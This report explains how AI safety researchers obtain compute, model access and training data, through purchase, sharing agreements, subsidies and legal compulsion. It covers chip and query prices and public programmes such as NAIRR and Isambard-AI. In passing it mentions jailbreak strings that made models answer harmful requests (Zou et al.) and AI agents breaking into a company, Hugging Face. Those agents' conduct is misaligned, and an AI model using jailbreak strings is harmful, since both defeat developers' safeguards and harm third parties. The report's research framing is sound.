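# How AI safety researchers obtain compute, model access and data from those who hold them

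## What safety researchers lack, who holds it, and four ways to obtain it

AI safety researchers study how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm, whether through misuse, by accident or by acting against their makers' intentions, and how to prevent it. Some of this work needs little more than a laptop, but much of it needs compute, model access or data that outside researchers rarely have. Compute is the computing power for training, running or studying models, usually measured in GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour). Model access here means access beyond what a paying customer gets, especially to frontier models, the most capable of their day. Data means the text a model learned from and the records of what it has done since.

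Cloud companies and public computing centres hold much of the compute. A few companies that train AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, hold the models and the data. Safety researchers at these developers have access to all three in-house. Researchers at universities, charities and government institutes have to buy access, ask for it, or get a law passed that requires it.

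### What goes undone

The shortage of compute is the easiest to quantify. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that industry produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024, and that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such models, identified none from academia. The article also cites a 2024 survey in which the typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing.

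Whether four chips are too few depends on the project. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) is a study in interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its inner workings. It used about 192 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H100 chip and 62 on the older A100, rented from the cloud company RunPod. Four H100s could do the H100 work in two days. The organisers of the *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), a competition for the NeurIPS 2026 conference, offer teams up to 10,000 GPU-hours on the newer H200 if their proposal justifies it. Four H200s would have to run continuously for 104 days to provide that much. A group with four chips and no cloud budget drops such a project or scales it down to a small model.

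Money often doesn't help researchers get the model access they need. For example, a researcher who wants to know when in training a new model began flattering its users needs checkpoints, the copies of the model that its developer saved during training. She can send the finished model a million queries and still see only how it behaves after training.

Without information about a model's training, researchers can struggle to draw sound conclusions about its behaviour. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) quotes a researcher who studied how training on human feedback changes behaviours that nobody trained for. Without the training data, the researcher could not tell whether a bad behaviour was "just something from the data" or a worrying generalisation. The paper also describes a November 2022 essay whose author, writing as janus, attributed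 a model's odd behaviour to training on human feedback. After publication, several credible sources told janus that the model had never had such training, so the explanation was wrong.

Researchers need transcripts for the same reason. In August 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, published an investigation of how OpenAI's agents behaved and reasoned when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face (listed on METR's *Featured Research* page). Such an investigation requires the agents' logs, which the company that ran the agents holds.

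### How much access is enough

Bucknall and Trager sort access into five kinds. Sampling means sending prompts and reading the model's answers, ideally with the probability it gave to each possible next word. Fine-tuning means training the model further. Inspecting means reading the model's internals, which include its weights and activations. Weights are the numbers learned in training, and activations are the numbers that pass through the network when it runs. Modifying means changing those internals while the model runs, such as switching off one component to see what effect that has. "Meta" access covers related materials and information, such as training data, checkpoints, design details, and families of models that differ in only one respect.

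To see which kinds researchers use, they went through 66 safety papers. Of the 37 papers by company researchers, 26 studied models that the researchers' own organisation had built. Of the 18 academic papers, one studied an in-house model, ten used openly available models and five used an API, which lets outsiders query a model that stays on the developer's computers. None of the 19 alignment papers or 25 interpretability papers relied on an API alone. The sample dates from April 2023 and leans towards industry, because it began with the publications of five AI organisations and then added papers that cited them. It also can't include projects that researchers gave up.

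The twelve interviews are better evidence for those. Seven interviewees, all academics, told Bucknall and Trager that they chose projects based on which models were available. One wanted to study how models keep track of variables, for example by remembering which word x stands for and which word y stands for. GPT-4 did this easily, but the open models of the time struggled, and it is not very useful to study the mechanism behind something a model can barely do. Open-weight models, which anyone may download, have improved so much since 2023 that this obstacle has probably gone, but the same problem arises whenever a behaviour first appears in a model whose internals outsiders cannot inspect.

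Needs differ a lot by field. People who test what a model can do managed mostly with sampling, but for interpretability, one interviewee said, "you'd need everything". Bucknall and Trager recommended a special research API with fine-tuning, output probabilities and old versions kept available. They left out model internals because they considered the internals too sensitive and the methods too immature, so interpretability researchers would have gained the least. *Model access for third parties*, a LessWrong post from mid-2026, is mainly about outsiders *using* the strongest models to speed up their own work. A commenter replied that *studying* the models requires other things, such as fine-tuning, a view of the internals and the ability to write the opening of a model's reply.

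*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sets out a more exact scheme for testing models for dangerous capabilities. It starts from the common division into black-box access (queries and answers only), grey-box access (some internal information as well) and white-box access (the system fully open). It then defines three access levels that also take into account what evaluators learn about the model and how long they get with it.

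| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box queries before release, including to checkpoints and to versions without refusal training; the raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer); safety filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data; control over sampling; log-probabilities of the output; the safety filters' responses | Full access to activations and gradients (which show how a change in each weight would alter the result); fine-tuning towards any objective; full access to the filters |
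| Information | System prompt; topics included in and excluded from the training data; safeguards and how well they perform; the developer's assertions about its own tests | Settings for tools and sampling; a detailed description of the developer's test methods | A breakdown of the training data; full internal reports and transcripts; filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | The same | More than 20 business days |

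Each higher level of access lets evaluators learn more about a model. Log-probabilities let them estimate how often a model would do a rare thing without drawing thousands of samples. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that a model has but does not show when asked. In open models, evaluators have used activations and gradients to find harmful behaviours that prompting missed. Time matters as much as any of these, because an evaluator with three weeks or less can seldom design new tests or rerun failed ones. The 20-day figure comes from the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply with European law. In practice, testers have had much less time. The outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less.

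Charnock and colleagues think developers could provide AL2 access today. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model. They relied on public reports, so private arrangements may give evaluators more access than they could see. Embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer, are a newer way to get deeper access. The scheme also suits testers better than it suits other researchers. Its lowest level includes checkpoints, but only for querying. Someone tracing how a behaviour formed inside the network would want to examine the checkpoints' internals, which requires AL3.

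### Why holders hold back

The most obvious reason for developers to withhold access is cost. Outsiders' queries use chips that could serve customers, and Bucknall and Trager expect developers to be reluctant unless the findings are valuable to them. Staff time may be a bigger obstacle. Staff have to negotiate terms, set up accounts and monitor the test, and those who know how to do this securely tend to have other work.

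Trade secrets and security are hard to separate, because the same leak can help a competitor or a criminal. An evaluator who sees log-probabilities can work out parts of a model's architecture. One with comprehensive access to activations can approximately reconstruct the weights, and anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. Even a model's size gives competitors a target. OpenAI's GPT-4 report of March 2023 cited both "the competitive landscape" and safety as reasons for withholding the model's size, hardware and training data. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported report from the defence think tank RUSI, sorts the security risks into seven categories, from theft of the model to access that outlasts the project.

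These risks are real, but they are reasons to put conditions on access more than to refuse it. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers, issue accounts that expire, log every action and show the most sensitive documents only on its premises, as firms in other industries do with their auditors. A commenter on the LessWrong post adds that if there are a fifth as many outsiders with access as employees who already have it, the total risk need not rise much.

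Transcripts of real conversations contain private information, such as medical worries, business plans and source code, that users did not expect a researcher to read. A developer that shares the transcripts may break the law or its promises to customers. Sharing training data also carries legal risks.

Developers seldom say that they refuse access because they fear bad findings, so there is little direct evidence of this motive. The incentive is obvious, though, and Charnock and colleagues list reputational damage from concerning behaviours among the risks of deeper access. A developer that refuses for this reason can truthfully cite security instead, and outsiders cannot tell the difference.

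### Four routes

Researchers get around this reluctance in four ways. The simplest is to pay for what they need, as the *Model Organism Lottery* team did when it rented chips. Another is a sharing agreement, under which a holder grants access on negotiated terms, often without payment by either side. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies also shared non-public information, such as how they use those models in-house.

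With subsidised access, the holder or a funder covers some or all of the price. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) records that Anthropic gives safety researchers $1,000 in API credits, sometimes more. It also records employee-level access for Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, which looks more like a sharing agreement, so the categories overlap. The last way is compulsory provision, where a law requires the holder to provide something whether or not it agrees to the terms.

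On any of these routes somebody has to settle three questions.

- **Allocation:** who gets the resource, and by what rule? A chip-rental firm serves whoever pays. The AIMO organisers read proposals. Anthropic chose the partners in Project Glasswing, its restricted release of a powerful model, for the critical software they run, and the LessWrong author observes that excellent security would not have got a safety group onto that list.
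- **Holdouts:** what happens when a holder whose consent the work needs refuses, stalls, or asks for far more than provision costs?
- **Compensation:** what does the holder get in return? METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but developers have supplied the access and the tokens (the units in which they meter use of a model). The developers therefore bear that part of the cost, and what they receive is an outside opinion that they can point to.

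### Taking with consent and taking at a price

Lawyers have a standard vocabulary for the difference between asking and compelling. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, begin with what they call an entitlement: when two parties' interests conflict, the law has to decide whose prevails. It must then decide how to protect the winner. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it from its holder at a price the holder accepts, so the holder has a veto. Under a liability rule, others may take it without consent if they pay a value that an outside body, such as a court, determines. (Some entitlements the law will not let people sell at all; that is inalienability.)

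Purchase, sharing agreements and subsidies all operate under a property rule, since the developer can turn down any offer. Under a liability rule, the developer must provide the resource at a price that a court or agency sets. If the developer must provide it without payment, the law has given the entitlement to the examiner from the start.

A society might override an owner's veto because holdouts can block a sale that would benefit everyone. Calabresi and Melamed give the example of Guidacres, a tract of land that 1,000 people own in equal parcels. A neighbouring town of 100,000 wants it for a park, and its citizens would pay $100 each on average, or $10 million in all. The owners value their parcels at $8,000 each, or $8 million in all, so a sale would leave owners and citizens $2 million better off in total. But each owner can guess that the town has money to spare, and if enough of them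 hold out for more than $10,000, the total price will exceed $10 million and the town won't buy. Compulsory purchase at an official valuation would get the park built. Citizens may also understate what the park is worth to them, hoping that their neighbours will pay. Funders may do the same with safety findings that benefit everybody.

The weakness of the liability rule is that a court has to set the price. If an owner says his parcel is worth $12,000 to him and neighbouring parcels sold for $10,000, the court can't tell from those sales whether he is bluffing or loves the place. A developer may likewise claim that a month of white-box access would expose very valuable secrets, and the court would have no comparable sales to consult.

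*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, the International Center for Law and Economics' commentary on the article, gives the usual rule of thumb that property rules suit things that are hard to value and easy to bargain over, while liability rules suit things that are easy to value and hard to bargain over. Access to an unreleased model is hard to value and hard to bargain over, so the rule of thumb doesn't favor either kind of rule. Chip time would be easy to value because it has a market price, but it is also what researchers least need to compel anyone to give them.

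### Holdouts and substitutes

That last point depends on whether substitutes exist. A researcher turned away by RunPod can rent an equivalent H100 from another firm, but only OpenAI can give her access to its unreleased models. Open-weight models are an adequate substitute when the question concerns language models in general, but not when it is whether a particular closed model is safe to release. Waiting for the release solves only part of the problem, because the version customers get has safeguards and rate limits that can hide what the model can do, and the findings come too late to affect the decision to release it.

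A holder can also be irreplaceable because a study needs several holders at once, as the town needed every parcel. Take four developers, and suppose that each agrees to a request with probability 0.7, independently of the others. (The figure is invented, for illustration.) A researcher who wants to try out a new method needs any one of them, and fails only if all four refuse:

1 − 0.3⁴ = 0.99

A researcher who wants to compare all four needs every one of them:

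0.7⁴ = 0.24

Although the four developers are equally willing to take part in either study, the first is nearly certain to go ahead, while the second, which compares all four, has about a one in four chance. For the comparison to have a 90% chance, each developer would have to agree with probability 0.97.

The weakest assumption here is that developers decide independently. They watch one another, and a request that three competitors have granted is awkward to refuse. If all four always made the same decision, both studies would have a 70% chance of going ahead. Real cases presumably lie between that and the figures above. METR got agreement from four out of four developers in early 2026, but one success is weak evidence about the odds, and studies that fail for lack of a signature are seldom reported.

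Getting developers to agree one at a time also has a drawback. Once three have signed, the whole comparison depends on the fourth, which can delay the study or demand control over what the researchers publish. The best protection is a study design that still produces some useful results with one developer missing. With the same 0.7 probability of each developer agreeing, the chance that at least three of the four agree is 65%.

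## Buying access on the market: rented chips, model queries and open models

Computing power is the easiest thing on the researchers' list to buy. A researcher opens an account with a cloud company, enters a card number and pays by the hour, and the company doesn't ask what the research is for. For a while it was also getting cheaper. The average price of an hour on Nvidia's H100 fell from $6.62 in the second half of 2023 to $2.79 in July 2025, according to the price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. (SemiAnalysis is a research firm that follows the chip industry.)

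### Renting chips

Rental prices stopped falling in late 2025. One-year contracts for an H100 hit a low of $1.70 an hour that October and rose to $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. From February to April, the firm listed on-demand H100s, which customers rent by the hour without a commitment, as sold out. Customers who already had chips would not give them up. Yet its average price hardly moved ($2.83 in February, $2.80 in March), so the average gave researchers little indication of how hard chips were to get.

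Rents then rose steeply. From January to late October they rose 160% for the H200, which has more memory than the H100, 120% for the newer B200 and 35% for the H100. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* attributes these figures to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In November Nvidia told investors that some customers were renewing multi-year leases on chips of the H100's generation at twice the original rent, according to ITHome's *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨*. Rents have since eased somewhat. SpaceX, which rents out its AI data centres, reportedly cut its price to smaller customers for chips of the B200's generation from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, according to Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*.

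Rental prices for H100 chips vary. In mid-October, an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The two figures come from different samples, so the gap between them doesn't show how much a buyer can negotiate off the advertised price. List prices vary even more, from $1.99 to $12.29 an hour, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026).

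Suppose a project needs eight GPUs for 14 days, or 8 × 14 × 24 = 2,688 GPU-hours. The table uses IntuitionLabs' list prices, the completed-rental index, and a late-November B200 estimate from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

| What the researcher rents | Per GPU-hour | 2,688 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| H100 from RunPod's community hosts | $1.99 | $5,349 |
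| H100 at the completed-rental index | $2.74 | $7,365 |
| H100 from Lambda, in a machine with eight | $3.99 | $10,725 |
| H100 from Amazon, on demand | $6.88 | $18,493 |
| H100 from Microsoft Azure, in a machine with eight | $12.29 | $33,036 |
| B200 at the late-November estimate | $9.52 | $25,590 |

A reasonable budget for renting eight H100s for two weeks is about $10,000. The same rental would have cost $8,037 at Lambda's 2025 price of $2.99 per GPU-hour, but the price has since risen by a third.

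A researcher who can tolerate interruptions pays much less. Azure rented out the same eight-GPU machine for $18.17 an hour instead of $98.32 if it could take the machine back at any time. That brings the cost of the fortnight down to about $6,100. This suits a long training run that saves its progress regularly better than it suits an evaluation with a deadline.

At these prices, almost anyone can afford a small study. *The Model Organism Lottery* used 192 H100-hours, which would cost $766 at the $3.99 an hour that RunPod now charges in its own secure data centres. But the 10,000 H200-hours that the AIMO challenge offers its most demanding teams would cost $65,300 at $6.53 an hour, the recent transaction price that Sen quotes.

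Chip time is also becoming easier to value. In December 2026 S&P Global Energy, which has long published reference prices for fuels and power, began publishing daily assessments of the price of renting four types of Nvidia chip in the United States. A funder can compare a quote with these assessments, and a court could use them to set a price for chip time that a provider was required to supply.

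### Buying queries

Developers charge for queries by the million tokens, with one rate for input (what the customer sends) and a higher one for output (what the model writes). An evaluation of 500 tasks, each using 2 million input tokens and 0.2 million output tokens, would use 1,000 million input tokens and 100 million output tokens in total. Volumes like these are plausible when the model works as an agent, taking many steps and rereading its earlier work at each one. Finout (2026), a company that sells software for tracking cloud bills, compared list prices in July 2026. At those prices, the evaluation would cost the following amounts.

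| Model | Input / output, per million tokens | 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $5 / $25 | $7,500 |
| GPT-5.5 | $5 / $30 | $8,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $10 / $50 | $15,000 |
| GPT-5.5-pro | $30 / $180 | $48,000 |

Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5.5, and CloudZero, another cost-tracking company, dates a price cut to September 22. At $4 and $20 per million tokens, the Opus evaluation would cost $6,000.

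The real bill can be well below or well above these totals. Developers charge less for input that they have recently processed and stored. CloudZero puts the charge for such a "cache hit" on Opus 5.5 at 5%. If that means 5% of the normal input rate, and 90% of an agent's input repeats what it sent before, caching cuts the input bill by about 85%, not counting any charge for storing the input. Repeated runs can raise the bill, because a model can behave differently each time it attempts a task and careful evaluators therefore run each task several times. Five runs on all four models in the table would cost $392,500 without caching.

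Over 2026, model queries became cheaper while renting chips became more expensive. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in November that token prices had dropped by nearly 60% since May, ITHome reports. The strongest models didn't all get cheaper, though. Opus 5 came out in July at the same price as the model it replaced.

### What developers won't sell, and to whom

All this money buys answers from a finished product with its safeguards on. No developer lists a price for a closed model's weights, its checkpoints, an unreleased model or a version without safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic do charge customers for a model's raw chain of thought, which they bill as output tokens, but they typically show only a summary of it. A researcher who wants to know whether a model planned to cheat on a test may therefore have paid for the passage that would answer the question without being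 able to read it.

Researchers cannot afford to buy a model's weights. The developer would want payment for the risk that the weights leak, and a leak could lose it everything it spent on training the model and everything it hopes to earn from it. Under the property rule that Calabresi and Melamed describe, the holder can set its own price, and any price a developer would accept is so far beyond a research budget that it amounts to a refusal.

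Paid access comes with conditions. OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers from bypassing its protective measures or using a model's output to develop competing models. The first rule covers much of the work of testing safeguards by attacking them. The second might apply to someone who trains a small model on a large model's answers to see which behaviors carry over. A developer that objects can end the study by closing the account.

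For the riskiest uses, developers also check who the customer is. OpenAI announced a pilot scheme for computer-security work with GPT-5.3-Codex, at the time its most capable model in that field, in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Ordinary customers get a model that OpenAI has trained to refuse clearly malicious requests, and automated monitors watch for suspicious activity. These measures also hinder honest users, since a request to find vulnerabilities in code looks the same whether the person asking owns the code or wants to break into it. The scheme therefore removes some of these obstacles for people whose identity and purpose OpenAI trusts. Security teams that need still more capable or more permissive models can express interest in a further, invitation-only programme.

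The scheme makes sense as a way to help defenders before attackers, but it is poorly suited to safety research. Members must still follow OpenAI's usage policies, and the announcement lists creating malware among the behaviour the scheme is meant to prevent. A researcher who wants to measure how well the model writes malware, a standard part of dangerous-capability testing, would have to ask it to write some, so she would need a separate agreement with OpenAI.

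Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, the model at the centre of Project Glasswing, from general sale because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. There is a good case for keeping such a model from anonymous buyers, but a much weaker one for keeping it from a known evaluator. Under this kind of release, though, the developer decides which kinds of customer get access, and it need not include people who study the model.

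Even access to rented chips can depend on the customer's country. ITHome, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Nvidia has told its data-centre and cloud partners that at least 51% of their service must go to customers outside China. Reportedly, the rule applies to future contracts and Nvidia's sales staff delivered it orally. It will make renting harder for Chinese companies, and presumably for Chinese safety researchers.

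### Open weights and open training data

Researchers can avoid most of these restrictions by using open-weight models. Once a developer has published the weights, anyone can download them, read the activations, remove the refusal training and retrain the model for any purpose. The licence may set conditions, but researchers don't need the company to approve each project. The company can't take back copies that people have already downloaded, though it can decline to publish its next model.

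Open models are free to download, but running them requires chips. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion weights. Stored at one byte each, they take up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone need 13 chips. In practice, a group would rent two machines with eight chips each, which costs about $21,500 for 14 days at Lambda's price. Retraining the model takes even more memory. Many open models fit on a single chip, and a group with a small budget will usually choose one of those.

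A model's final weights reveal very little about how training produced them, and most companies that publish weights don't publish the training data. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, publishes its OLMo models with the training text, the training code and many of the checkpoints. A researcher who wants to know when a model starts to flatter its users can test successive OLMo checkpoints. If she suspects that certain documents caused this, she can find them in the training text, remove them, retrain from an earlier checkpoint and see whether the model still flatters users.

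EleutherAI, a research group that began as an online community, designed its Pythia models (2023) for comparisons across model sizes and stages of training. They come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights. EleutherAI trained every size on the same data in the same order and saved 154 checkpoints of each. If a behaviour appears only in the large models, differences in the data can't explain it.

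The drawback is that these models are small. The largest in the OLMo 3 series of November 2025 has 32 billion weights, about a thirtieth as many as Kimi K2. Researchers can see everything about models some way behind the frontier, but much less about the models that worry them most.

How far open-weight models generally trail closed ones depends on the measure. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by about three months on average, on an index that combines many benchmarks. A year earlier, it had looked at benchmarks one at a time and found lags of between 5 and 22 months. The three-month figure is an average and predates all the models of 2026, so it is a rough guide at best. It also probably understates the gap that matters for safety, because it excludes models that developers are still using only in-house.

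A lag of a few months hardly matters to someone who studies how refusal training works inside a network, or who tests whether a new monitoring tool catches misbehaviour that the researchers planted, since such a project can easily take longer than that. The lag is a serious problem for someone who wants to influence the release of a particular closed model. Researchers can't answer some questions with open models at all, because the safeguards on a commercial system include filters and monitors that run on the developer's servers, and only the developer knows what its customers do with the model.

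Some findings from open models may or may not hold for closed ones, and researchers can sometimes check. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) used the weights of open models to compute strings of odd-looking text that made those models answer harmful requests, then tested the same strings on closed models through the API. The strings often worked on GPT-3.5 but only about 2% of the time on Claude 2, so testing one closed model would not have shown how the other would respond. This kind of check also works only for behaviour that customers can see, so it can't confirm that a mechanism found in an open model exists in a closed one.

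### What happens when price decides

Selling access is a quick and unusually neutral way to allocate it. Researchers don't have to write a proposal or persuade a committee, a chip-rental firm has no stake in what they find, and a team with an unfashionable idea pays the same as everyone else. But nobody compares projects, so two groups may pay full price to run the same experiment while a better one isn't run for lack of $10,000.

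Well-funded buyers often pay less for each hour of chip time. Google charges $88.49 an hour for a machine with eight H100s on demand and $38.86 to a customer who commits for three years, according to IntuitionLabs. A researcher with a 14-day project can't make that commitment. SpaceX's price cut brought its smaller customers closer to the bulk rates that Anthropic and Google's parent company already had. Sen writes that Anthropic's payments to SpaceX should reach $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, which works out to more than $100,000 every minute and a half.

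The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies, ran a call for proposals titled *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP* that closed on October 31, 2026. Grants typically range from $30,000 to $100,000. One part of the call funds computing clusters that people own and run themselves, whereas other charities, such as the Center for AI Safety, lend out time on a shared cluster. Foresight argues that renting exposes researchers' data, that prices are rising, and that the big cloud companies or a government may one day put the chips to other uses.

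The shortage of early 2026 gives some support to the worry about access. Whether owning saves money depends on how much the chips are used. An H100 costs between $25,000 and $40,000, according to IntuitionLabs. At $2.74 an hour, the same money would rent one continuously for 12 to 20 months, before counting the rest of the machine, the electricity and someone to maintain it. A group that uses its chips a quarter of the time would need four to seven years to break even, and GPUs are usually assumed to have a useful life of six. Rising rents shorten these periods, and selling idle hours, which Foresight encourages, would shorten them further. Still, for a group with occasional projects, security and reliability are stronger reasons to own chips than cost.

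If a grant is spent on renting chips instead, $30,000 to $100,000 buys roughly 11,000 to 36,000 H100-hours at $2.74 an hour, enough for 4 to 13 projects of the size priced above. Alternatively, a $100,000 grant would cover all four model evaluations in the earlier table, once each, with about $21,000 left over.

A researcher who needs such a grant loses much of the advantage of buying access. Foresight takes about three months to review an application. It judges how far the project would reduce existential risk from AI, requires grantees to publish their code and data, and strongly prefers people who will work in person at one of its sites. H200 rents also rose by about 10% a month on average between January and October 2026. At that rate, a fixed budget would buy a quarter fewer hours after the three-month review.

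## Free computing time from public and charitable clusters

Researchers who can't afford to rent chips can apply for free time on machines that governments, companies or charities pay for. Awards are usually in GPU-hours, so unlike cash grants, they don't lose value when rental prices rise. But applicants have to fit their project to the theme of a call, write a proposal, and wait for a decision and sometimes for a turn on the machine.

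### The National AI Research Resource

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024. It gives American researchers and teachers free use of computers, models and data. Some of the computers belong to universities and national laboratories, and companies contribute others in kind. NSF lists $30 million in support from Nvidia, including $24 million of time on Nvidia's own cloud, and $20 million in cloud credits from Microsoft. The cloud company Voltage Park, which joined later, gave a million GPU-hours. The dollar figures probably overstate what the gifts cost the companies, since giving away spare capacity costs them less than the list price.

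Donors can also choose what researchers use their gifts for. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluations and the effects of AI on society. Microsoft's gift included tools for research on the fairness, reliability and security of AI, though NSF doesn't say how much of the $20 million they account for. Anthropic offered access to its Claude model to ten researchers working on climate change.

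Safety was more prominent in the pilot's first call for proposals. *NAIRR Pilot Takes Flight with First Call for AI-Related Research Proposals* (Dillon, 2024) reports that the call sought projects on "safe, secure and trustworthy AI". Its goals included testing and verifying AI systems, making models easier to interpret and harder to attack, and ensuring that they meet safety guarantees. Most academic safety research would fit that list, but the organisers would also consider projects in healthcare, the environment and education. They reviewed proposals every two weeks until the computing time ran out, which favoured early applicants.

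The Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024) lists work on the safety and security of language models alongside projects to map permafrost from satellite images and identify farm pests. Twenty-seven of the projects ran on NSF-funded machines and eight on the Department of Energy's.

By April 2025, researchers had made more than 600 requests to the NAIRR Pilot, and 350 approved projects were under way, according to *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025). Agencies supplied resources to 266 projects, and companies supplied them to 172, including some that also used agency resources. Approving over half of requests is generous, although some of the awards were small. Applicants must be based in the United States, and successful applicants typically already have research funding. Applicants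 can start with a trial of up to three months, which reviewers approve in about two weeks, according to *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research*, a guide by UCR Research Computing for the university's own staff. A full award typically lasts a year and goes through ordinary peer review.

Nobody seems to have published the share of allocations that went to safety research. Antypas breaks the allocations down by scientific field, but safety research is spread across fields. One of her examples, a University of Washington project on removing backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave), would presumably count as computer science, along with many projects that have nothing to do with safety.

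The NAIRR pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but NSF is now making it a permanent part of its research infrastructure, GovExec (2026) reports. In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run an operations centre with its counterpart in Texas. By then the pilot had served about 900 research teams and educators, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). The new money pays for a website, user support and coordination between suppliers. Even if the centre spent all of it on renting H100s at $2.74 an hour, it could keep only about 290 running for five years, so NAIRR will still depend on computers supplied by others.

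NAIRR is also not yet established in law, so NSF or its partners can scale it back. A bipartisan group of senators reintroduced a bill in 2026 to establish it in law, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*. Computing time through ACCESS, which coordinates researchers' use of academic supercomputers, is uncertain too. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* notes that NSF's current award for ACCESS ends in 2027.

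NAIRR's emphasis has moved away from safety since the first call. NSF now lists four goals for it: faster discovery, a larger AI workforce, wider use of computing resources and, last, "interpretability, security and trust". Bruch quotes no one on safety and links the operations centre to the Genesis Mission, a White House initiative to speed up science with AI.

All the figures for NAIRR count awards, and people don't always use what they receive. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten schemes that offer academics AI models or computing time, including NAIRR. Seven reported nothing about how much recipients used or what they achieved with it. Lavinda herself received a workspace for 25 people on an AI service, but her university required a review even of free tools. Eighteen days after requesting a review, she had received only an automated ticket. One unanswered request is weak evidence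 about universities in general, and a supercomputer account may raise fewer questions than an AI subscription. Still, a funder that counts only awards can't tell whether an allocation led to research or expired unused.

### Isambard-AI and the UK's open call

The British government owns more of what it gives away. Its AI Research Resource consists mainly of two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, according to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. If all of them ran day and night for a year, they would supply

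5,448 × 24 × 365 = 47.7 million GPU-hours.

Maintenance and gaps between jobs reduce that somewhat. Dawn adds 1,024 Intel chips. The government has promised £1 billion to expand the country's public computing power twentyfold by 2030.

Researchers and companies apply through different routes depending on how much computing time they want. The UK government's *AI open access call* (2026) describes the largest route, which was the open call of summer 2026.

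| Route | For whom | GPU-hours per project | Time to use them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | First-time users and people testing code or methods | Up to 10,000 | 3 months |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized companies developing AI products | Up to 20,000 | 3 months |
| Innovator (closed January 2026) | Larger teams and partnerships | 50,000 to 150,000 | 6 months |
| Open call (closed July 2026) | UK researchers and AI developers | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months |

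The open call offered about 8 million GPU-hours in total, a sixth of what Isambard-AI could supply in a year. That is enough for 160 projects of the smallest size or five of the largest. Winners get computing time but no money. An academic project leader must be a lecturer or more senior. Companies and other non-academic applicants must cover part of the project's cost, at least 30% for a small organisation doing industrial research.

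The government named six priority areas: AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion energy, materials science, medical research and quantum technology. Safety isn't among them, so a safety researcher would have to present her project as AI for scientific discovery, which covers new algorithms and software tools. A tool that finds errors in a protein-design model might qualify, but a study of whether chatbots deceive their users probably wouldn't, because assessors score each proposal on how well it matches the priority areas.

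Many safety projects are also too small for the open call. Eight GPUs running for two weeks use 2,688 GPU-hours, about a twentieth of the minimum. The Gateway route suits a project of that size better, since it allows up to 10,000 GPU-hours and its guidance doesn't restrict applicants to the six priority areas. A group could complete a respectable interpretability study within that limit if it can describe the work as a test of new methods and finish in three months.

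Competition for the machines is intense. By June 2026 the Sovereign AI Fund, through which the government backs British AI start-ups, had received over 200 applications in three months for more than 67 million GPU-hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Isambard-AI would need about 17 months to supply that much, even if it served no one else. Some applicants will have asked for more than they need because the hours are free, but even half of the hours requested by start-ups alone would take up about 70% of the machine's capacity for a year.

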